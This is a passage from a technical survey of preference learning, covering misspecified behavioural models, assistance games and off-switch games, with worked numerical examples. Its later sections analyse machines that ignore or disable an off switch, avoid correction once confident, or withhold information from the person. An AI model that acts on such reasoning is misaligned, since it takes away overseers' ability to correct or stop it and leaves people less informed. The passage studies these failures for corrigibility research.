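More data strengthens the inference that the person prefers the near café. After 20 mornings at the same rate, the odds in its favour are about 9 million to 1. A lower beta only slows this down. With a beta of 0.5, the probability is 88% after ten mornings and still approaches 1 with more data. Treating beta as unknown doesn't help either, because the best fit is a beta of about 0.85 with a preference for the near café, which reproduces the observed rate of 7 in 10 exactly.

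A better model of the person helps. Suppose habit takes the person to the near café on 66% of mornings, and on the rest they choose by the Boltzmann formula with beta at 2. Someone who prefers the far café then goes there on 0.34 × 0.88, or 30%, of mornings, while someone who prefers the near café goes to the far one on only 4%. Given the same ten mornings, a learner using this model would assign a probability of about 98% to the person preferring the far café.

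Habits are one of many things that can mislead a learner about a person's preferences. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours has to find another reason for the trip, such as a liking for walks. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may conclude that someone who keeps forgetting their password enjoys resetting it. Predicting behaviour accurately does little to prevent such mistakes. If a person spends 99 days on a dull task to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that thinks they enjoy dull tasks predicts 99 of the days correctly. A learner that understands the goal but has some details slightly wrong may predict less accurately.

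### How much error each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. In its framework, one behavioural model produces the person's real behaviour, and the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner sees the person's exact policy and infers a reward function that would produce it under the assumed model. In the café case, if the learner keeps beta at 2 but can fit any difference in value, it infers that the near café is worth 0.42 more.

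The learner's model of the person is robust to the way the person actually behaves if the inferred reward function is close enough to the true one whatever the person wants. The inferred function must also be close enough when the model is correct, and the model must not rule out anything the person does. Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". Under the looser one, the two functions must have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable.

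The optimal model tolerates no error, even by the looser standard. A learner that uses it assumes that the person takes all of the best actions and no others. If the person ever takes a worse action, or leaves out one of the best, the learner infers the wrong set of best actions. For example, if someone prefers one café but visits both, the learner concludes that they find the two equally good.

Boltzmann rationality does better. A learner that assumes it is guaranteed to find the right best policies if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The exact probabilities don't have to follow the formula. The café-goer doesn't meet this condition because their most likely choice is not their best one. A traveller who follows maximum causal entropy can also fail to meet it, if they usually take the direct train to allow for mistakes. The learner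 would then conclude that the direct train is best even for someone who never misses a connection.

The stricter standard, recovering the whole ranking of policies, permits much less error in the model. The learner is sure to meet it only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, as the model assumes, and only beta is wrong. Halving beta affects behaviour in the same way as halving every reward, which doesn't change the order of policies. Other errors can change the order. Suppose someone likes coffee best, hot chocolate second and tea third, but out of habit has coffee on 60% of mornings, tea on 30% and chocolate on 10%. The learner gets the coffee right but ranks tea above chocolate, so it will serve the wrong drink when the coffee runs out. Maximum causal entropy has the same limit, with alpha in place of beta.

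### A discount factor that is slightly off

These results assume that the learner knows the person's discount factor and the transition probabilities. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong, no standard model guarantees that the learner will find even the best policies correctly. But their test did not distinguish small errors from large ones, and they supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies.

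A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the test with a distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and found that this need not be true. The distance uses the scale from 0 to 1 described in the previous section. To compute it, they remove from each reward function whatever potential shaping and next-state redistribution can change, scale both functions to the same length, and take half the distance between them. Two functions that rank all policies in opposite orders are 1 apart. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. Any function that expresses a preference is also about 0.5 from one that gives zero for everything, so an error of 0.5 is as bad as concluding that the person wants nothing at all.

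There is a proof that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds for all three standard models in any environment where actions make a difference.

Their explanation uses three states, which could be a home, a bakery and an office. The person can go to the office directly or by way of the bakery. Suppose the direct trip has a true reward of 1 and each leg of the detour has a reward of 0. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the person's is 0.89. Reshaping the rewards with a potential of 200 at the bakery, using the learner's 0.9, adds 180 to the leg into the bakery and subtracts 200 from the leg out.

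| | True rewards | Reshaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 1 | 1 |
| Home to bakery | 0 | 180 |
| Bakery to office | 0 | −200 |
| Value of the detour at 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the detour at 0.89 | 0 | 2 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0 under the reshaped rewards, so the learner can't tell the two columns apart. At 0.89 it is worth 180 − 178 = 2, which beats the direct trip. The learner may therefore infer rewards that, under the person's own discount factor, favour going past the bakery every day. As before, a large enough potential can have this effect however small the mismatch between the discount factors is.

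The figure of 0.5 follows from the same kind of ambiguity. Two people can behave identically at a discount factor of 0.89 but have reward functions that are almost opposite when compared at 0.9. The learner gives the same answer for both people, and since their reward functions are almost 1 apart, that answer cannot be much closer than 0.5 to both functions.

Nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates cover a wide range, and that researchers often choose the value somewhat arbitrarily. The error is harmless in one case, when the learner uses the same value, say 0.9, both to infer the rewards and to plan, and stays in the same environment. It then recommends whatever the person did most often, which is the best action if the person is Boltzmann-rational. But the learner could have done this by copying the person, without inferring any rewards.

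A wrong transition model causes the same trouble through next-state redistribution. Suppose the shop is open 8 times in 10 and the person knows this, but the learner believes it is open 9 times in 10. The true reward for walking there is −0.5 whether the shop is open or closed. The learner can't rule out a reward function that gives −11 for finding the shop open and 94 for finding it closed, because at the learner's odds this also averages −0.5 (−9.9 + 9.4). At the real odds it averages 10 (−8.8 + 18.8), so a machine that used this function would send the person to the shop every morning for the high reward of finding it closed.

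### Small differences of any kind

The person's behaviour may also differ slightly from the model in ways unrelated to discounting or shop hours. A finite record adds further differences, because its frequencies never exactly match the person's true probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model is safe against such differences. In a continuous model, a small change in the reward function makes only a small change in the policy. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous. However small the difference in behaviour, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one can be almost 1.

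Suppose one person prefers tea by 0.01 and another prefers coffee by 0.01. With beta at 1, the first picks tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. A shift of half a percentage point makes one look like the other, though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate admit that this is not too worrying by itself, since few people have rewards so close to zero. But they show that considering only reward functions of a fixed, larger size does not help, because a large function can consist almost entirely of potential shaping and contain only a tiny real preference.

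How much the confusion matters depends on how much the person cares about the drink. Someone who hardly cares loses little by getting the wrong one, but the distance doesn't reflect this because it scales every reward function to the same length. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically also picks tea about half the time, and could lose a lot. The learner can't tell these two people apart, because behaviour reveals only beta multiplied by the difference in value.

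### A more hopeful theorem

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about the same question. Their learner picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under its model of the person. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model gives the person's true action probabilities and grows when the person often takes actions to which the model assigns low probability. They measure the error in the inferred rewards by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

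Their first theorem is a negative result for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half the largest possible. This is true even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

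In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter determines whether low or high numbers give more reward. The person's parameter is close to 0, so low numbers give more. But the person also greatly overvalues a tiny interval around one high number, and the only recorded choice is that number. The learner therefore infers a parameter close to 1. Because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow, the person's overall behaviour can be almost identical to what the model predicts. They think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

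Their second theorem gives a guarantee on average over possible records:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The average is over the situations that the person actually meets. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so it is worth improving behavioural models. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter always bends downwards, by at least an amount that c sets. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises and then more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla.

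Hong and colleagues apply this to two biases. One is a wrong belief about how the world works, such as people's tendency to overestimate their control over chance events. The other is myopia, which they model as a discount factor lower than the learner assumes. In both cases the divergence is at most a constant multiplied by the size of the bias. For a wrong discount factor the constant is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

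where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and the real discount factor. With the kitchen's three actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the constant is about 545, which limits the divergence to about 5.5. That is a weak limit. A divergence of 5.5 would allow a person who always takes an action that the model expects 0.4% of the time. The real divergence may be much smaller, but the formula guarantees little unless the discount factors are extremely close.

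### Why the theorems disagree

A discount factor that is off by 0.01 therefore has a limited effect according to one paper and a potentially disastrous one according to the other. Behaviour changes little in both papers, but their different assumptions lead to different conclusions about whether similar behaviour implies similar rewards.

Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance. Doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but the distance between the original and doubled rewards can be huge. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are very close, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist and leave them to future work. They chose not to measure how well a machine would perform with the inferred rewards, because there is always some environment in which a small disagreement leads to a large loss.

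Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate problem, but their assumption of strong log-concavity rules it out. If two sets of parameters produced the same behaviour, strong log-concavity would require every action to be more likely at the point halfway between them, which is impossible because the probabilities sum to one. The assumption excludes the reshaped column of the bakery table, on which the negative result depends. Both theorems can therefore be true, and the disagreement is about which assumptions suit real people.

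Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether to expect it in typical cases. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best for low and high values of a parameter but not for those in between. The café-goer is another counterexample. Habit takes them to the near café at least 66% of the time, however much they dislike it, so the curve for that choice is almost flat at first and then bends upwards, which strong log-concavity rules out. The assumption fails even though the chocolate and vanilla intuition holds for this person, who never switches to a café because it has got worse.

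Hong and colleagues' doubts about contrived cases also apply to Skalse and Abate's negative results. Nobody would expect a person to get a reward of 180 from entering a bakery and −200 from leaving it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, where a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. If the true function is probably simple and the learner prefers simple functions, a guarantee that holds among simple functions may be enough.

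Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in which the error in the inferred rewards shrank as the behavioural model improved. But they warn that someone who relies on their bound when its assumption fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

Villin and colleagues, whose learner chooses the environments in which to watch someone, give another positive result. If the learner is somewhat wrong about how random the person is, its guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of the ideal in the learner's model. The error is the value the machine loses, not the distance between reward functions, so potential shaping that doesn't change the machine's choices doesn't add to it.

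### People whose plans change

The discounting so far has been exponential, meaning that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ as much as one now. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. Its weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

Hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds just because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys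 the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

When people discount non-exponentially, their preferences can change over time, which makes it unclear what the best policy is. Someone who plans to go to the gym might stick to the plan, give up at the door, or foresee giving up and never buy the membership. Skalse and Abate therefore build three new behavioural models, each a version of Boltzmann rationality. Most of their results concern tasks that always end, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They prove that if a person discounts in any way other than exponentially, their best policy cannot, in general, be identified from their behaviour, even when the learner uses the right behavioural model and has unlimited data. Under exponential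 discounting, it can be identified from the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person.

A learner that assumes the wrong form of discounting can do even worse. Steinhardt and Evans consider Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Suppose the work has a utility of −1 on the day she does it, the finished paper has a utility of 2.5 a day later, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she waits. The same calculation leads her to wait each day until the last, when working is worth 0.25 and not working is worth 0, so she does the work.

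Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on a version of this problem. One assumed that Alice discounts rationally and makes random mistakes. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she wrote it on the last possible day, the learner's estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because it now attributed all her behaviour to randomness. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

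### Several imperfect people

Some learners don't need a formula for how people make mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several people who share one reward function but all act suboptimally. The learner receives a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit.

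Kim and colleagues scale the rewards so that none is negative and they add up to 1. If the far café is worth 1 and the near one 0, the habitual visitor, who goes to the near café 7 times in 10, falls short by 0.7 on average. Given a limit of 0.7, the learner avoids being confidently wrong but can rule out nothing, since this person would fall short by only 0.3 even if the near café were worth 1 and the far one 0.

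A second person has the same taste but a weaker habit. They reach the far café 9 times in 10, and their shortfall is limited to 0.1. If the near café were better by h, this person would fall short by 0.9 × h, so h can be at most about 0.11, and the learner now knows that the near café is at best slightly better.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of possible reward functions, provided that the limits are true. They also prove that the error in the remaining reward functions is small under either of two conditions. The first is that some blend of the people's behaviour comes close to optimal and their limits are tight. The second is that, for every reward function that is badly wrong, at least one person's behaviour contradicts it. This second condition can be met with a finite number of people, and none of them needs to be close to optimal.

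They also compare their method with maximum entropy using a separate beta for each person, and with a method that learns from rankings of the people. For each, they construct data where their own guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight while the other method's error stays above a fixed amount. Methods that fit probabilities tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, which is the mistake the first café learner made.

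The limits are the weak point, because a person's shortfall depends on the true rewards, which nobody can observe. With a limit of 0.2 for the habitual visitor, the learner would have concluded that the far café is better by at most 0.29, which excludes the true difference of 1. The limits are therefore normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They are weaker than a full behavioural model and seem most reasonable where people's skill is already known, such as when trainees and experts do the same job.

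### People who are still learning what they like

A person may also make poor choices because they don't yet know what they want. Someone new to a film service may watch a range of genres before finding out that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a machine can infer from such a person's choices when it can't see how much they enjoyed each one.

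They describe the person in two ways. The first assumes only that the person is "no-regret", meaning that their total regret, the reward they have missed so far, grows more slowly than the number of choices. If it grows like the square root of that number, for example, someone who has missed 10 units of reward after 100 choices will have missed 100 units after 10,000, so the average loss per choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

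The machine can learn such a person's best choice by assuming that whatever they chose last is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total regret is then at most 1 more than the person's. But it can't learn much else. A viewer who picks a thriller every evening has no regret if thrillers are the only films they like, and also has none if they like all films equally. Their choices look the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish them, and the error in the inferred rewards does not shrink with time. The machine therefore can't work out what to suggest when the thrillers run out.

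In the other description, the person follows the Boltzmann formula using their current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true ones. The machine can then recover all the rewards by counting choices. Suppose a viewer has watched 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries, and beta is 1. The machine takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three logarithms, which gives 1.07 for thrillers, −0.19 for comedies and −0.88 for documentaries. The viewer's early experiments distort the counts, but those experiments make up a shrinking share of the record.

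Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error falls towards zero if the person learns quickly enough and keeps choosing every option at least some of the time. The guarantee is weak for options the person rarely picks. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the machine can also predict the person's choice probabilities with a similar guarantee.

Both descriptions require that people eventually act on their true preferences, which the café-goer does not do. They lose an average of 0.7 on each visit for as long as the habit lasts, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of visits, and neither guarantee applies to them.

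## Proofs about acting while unsure what the person wants

The learners in the previous sections finish inferring preferences before anyone relies on the result. A household robot has to act while it is still unsure what the person wants, and its actions affect what it learns. For example, it can ask whether the person wants tea or coffee instead of counting how many cups of each they drink. Most proofs about such machines use the assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward function that only the person knows at the start.

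### Why teaching pays

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to behave this way infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own work is worth only 1, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's work is worth 0.02 less and the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of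 each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone who ignored the effect on the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Asking the person questions can help the robot in the same way, as long as the answers might change what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, as if that average were the known reward function.

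Teaching was also tested in a simulation, where a program steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were rewarding. A program acting as an expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A program that chose its route to be informative visited the other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the informative routes.

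### What it costs to compute

Games in which two players share a reward but each has private information are among the hardest planning problems in computer science. The time needed to solve them can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the game. The basic assistance game is easier because the only private information is the reward function.

To show this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except the reward function. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make two staples if you prefer staples, and one of each if you hardly care". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker plans with part of the situation hidden. The number of possible situations is the number of states times the number of possible reward functions. The robot does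 not need to remember the history of the game, because it can act well using only the current state and its current probabilities for the reward functions.

With three actions and ten possible reward functions, the coordinator must still choose among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules for the person at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search by using the fact that the person has full information, which cuts the computation by an exponential factor. The method also allows for a person who is not perfectly rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the person taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

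Lazarski and Fisac (2026) prove in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that some games are easy enough to solve in a single round. ("Corrigible" means people can correct or stop the machine.) In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked one block on another. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

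Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person wants the squat shape, and interprets the person's moves literally, as if they were building alone. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the squat shape always does this, and someone who wants the tall shape does it half the time, so the probability of "squat" rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes it. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape. A person who wants the squat shape therefore can't get it, however rational the robot assumes them to be. This happens whenever the starting probability is below one third.

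A robot that expects the person to teach it knows the goal after one move, whatever its starting probabilities. Someone who wants the tall shape does best to put their block on top, where nobody can misread it, so a block at the side must mean "squat".

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible play for the whole game if the person and robot are both fully rational and two conditions hold. Every goal must have signalling moves that are not the best moves for any other goal. Signalling must also lose no reward, so that the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Under these conditions, a computer can find the best play about as quickly as if the goal were known. The paperclip example fails the second condition, since the person with θ at 0.49 had to give up 0.02 to send the signal.

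The person also has to be teaching. The table shows the average score, out of 2, when the squat shape has a probability of 0.2.

| | Person builds as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes moves literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot expects teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A robot that expects teaching does worst with someone who isn't teaching, because it takes half of the people building the tall shape to want the squat one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a teaching-aware robot with a literal person. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so that pair scores at least as well as a literal person with a teaching-aware robot. Replacing the literal person with a teaching one can't lower the score, because a teaching person chooses the best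 moves for a literal robot.

This suggests that a designer who is unsure about the users should build the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac answer that a teaching-aware robot responds more to what people do, so users have more control. In the block example, someone who learns the convention can get either shape, including the squat one, which nobody can get from the literal robot. Their tests involved no people, so trials would be needed to find out how quickly real users learn such conventions.

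### The off switch

A machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once without giving the person a chance to object, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

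Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes mistakes, the action happens only when it is worth +10, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot shares the person's reward, so it waits.

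Waiting is worth more because the person's decision carries information. If lightning hit the switch at random, with the same probability as the person, waiting would be worth 2 times the chance of no strike, which is at most 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

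If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4, this equals the 2 that the robot gets by acting at once. Above 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. If acting would either gain or lose 10, waiting is worthwhile only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

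| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, a robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if it waits for a person who ever makes mistakes. This can be the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation is the same when the robot is certain and wrong.

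*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar results for a robot that estimates a person's utilities from their messages. The robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utilities.

A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula, under which people err less when more is at stake. With beta at 1, someone would wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but one worth 10 only about once in 20,000 times. When the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, they prove that

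gain from waiting = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × chance of a correction

The mean and variance are those of the robot's estimate. Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random, and the term before it is what the robot gains because they aren't.

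Designers have a reason not to make the robot as uncertain as possible, because unnecessary doubt can lead it to wait when acting would be better. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 that an action is good, the designer has fixed the robot's estimate at 0.6, and the person errs 20% of the time. The robot waits for the person to decide, which is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, although acting would have been worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

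### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

These theorems assume that the robot's probabilities are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works out the effect of a programming error in a game where a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has a plus sign in place of the minus. A faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person reveals about θ, even if ordered to take the safe one. There is a 5% chance that the code is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting −50 lowers the average by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative and the person would do better not to use the robot.

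Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the machine treats an order to shut down as more evidence about θ. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey that order, the person can first tell it to take the safe action, then shut it down if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can.

Rewarding the machine for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a working machine shuts itself down. Carey also tried a reward equal to whatever the machine would have received by carrying on, so that both options give the same reward. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's reward, and fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example by letting the machine use the switch for spare parts.

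Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible. He proposes a small module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks this is feasible within assistance games but does not give a design.

### Deference that wears off

Even without a bug, the robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this defeats the off-switch argument, because a machine can refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it has learned all it can, and then act on the result. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out this argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

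In the off-switch game, suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so waiting for their decision is worth 5. Suppose also that the robot could disable the switch and study the person, losing 0.5 but finding out for certain whether the action is good. That would be worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the robot would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and noted that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model.

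If the robot does learn what the person wants, the person is also better off by 0.5. Yudkowsky worries about a machine that settles on something wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine that has learned to care about people's favourite colour but otherwise values only paperclips. It would ask for the colour and then fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

Russell replied that disabling the off switch and watching is itself an action, so a machine that isn't sure this is harmless will ask permission first. He added that a machine becomes certain of something terrible only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that, even without becoming certain, the machine will stop asking once it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expects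 any learning rule that people can now write to end up far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wants that nobody can correct.

The café learner from the previous section suggests that this does not require a strange starting point. It gave the truth a probability of 0.5, then became 99.97% sure of the opposite in ten mornings because its model left out habit. By the rule in the table above, a robot this sure would defer only to someone who is wrong less than 3 times in 10,000, but its own model, with beta at 2, predicts that the person errs about 12% of the time. If the person objected once to the near café, the robot would lower its odds from about 3,000 to 1 to about 400 to 1 and drive there anyway. A model that included habit would avoid the mistake, which supports Russell. Yudkowsky doubts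 that anyone can write a model that includes every factor like this.

Russell also objected to the idea that learning what people want only moves the difficulty to the design of the learning rule. He pointed out that writing a procedure for square roots is progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that a machine with a faulty rule would still not let anyone edit it.

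### When neither sees everything

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. An AI assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

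| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can only go by the version. They say no on 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can infer that any question is about modern code, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, so the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without asking a perfectly rational person.

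Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, the pair loses nothing by leaving the decision to that side. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In one variant, the version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and an assistant whose user sees only the first digit always asks. When the user sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

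One remedy is to let the assistant describe the code. If it can tell the person everything it has seen, it can always defer without making the outcome worse. In the file example, it would say "legacy" or "modern", the person would make the right decision every time, and the average would be 2. But if it can send only a few different messages, adding one more can make it defer less.

An assistant may also gain by limiting what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, another paper that Russell co-wrote, study actions that give the person less information than some other action with the same effects. They find three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the person's goals might take one:

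- It can use the interference as a signal, to pass on something that only it knows.
- If the person thinks only about immediate rewards, withholding information can work as a question, because the person's choice then reveals more about what they want.
- A Boltzmann-rational person may make worse decisions with more information.

As an example of the last reason, suppose one route to work is always better than another, by 10 on half of all days and by 2 on the rest. With beta at 1, someone who checks the traffic each morning takes the worse route on about 12% of the days when the difference is 2, and loses an average of 0.12 a day across all days. Someone who knows only the average difference, 6, takes the worse route on 0.25% of days and loses about 0.015 a day. An assistant that maximises this person's reward would therefore hide the traffic report.

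Some of these incentives go away under better conditions. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, though its individual actions may. The incentive to withhold information as a way of learning the person's preferences disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant what they want. If the person knows the assistant's policy, which users of real assistants rarely do, interference makes them less sure about the world but does not give them false beliefs.

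### When there may be no reward function

Every proof above assumes that the person has a reward function for the machine to be unsure about. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this assumption makes a false claim about human values, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. But a reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

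Suppose someone can't choose between a job near their ageing parents and a better one abroad. If they valued the jobs exactly equally, an extra £100 a year for either one would decide it, but for most people it wouldn't. A learner that sees such people split evenly will infer that the jobs are equally good and wrongly predict that the extra £100 would decide the choice.

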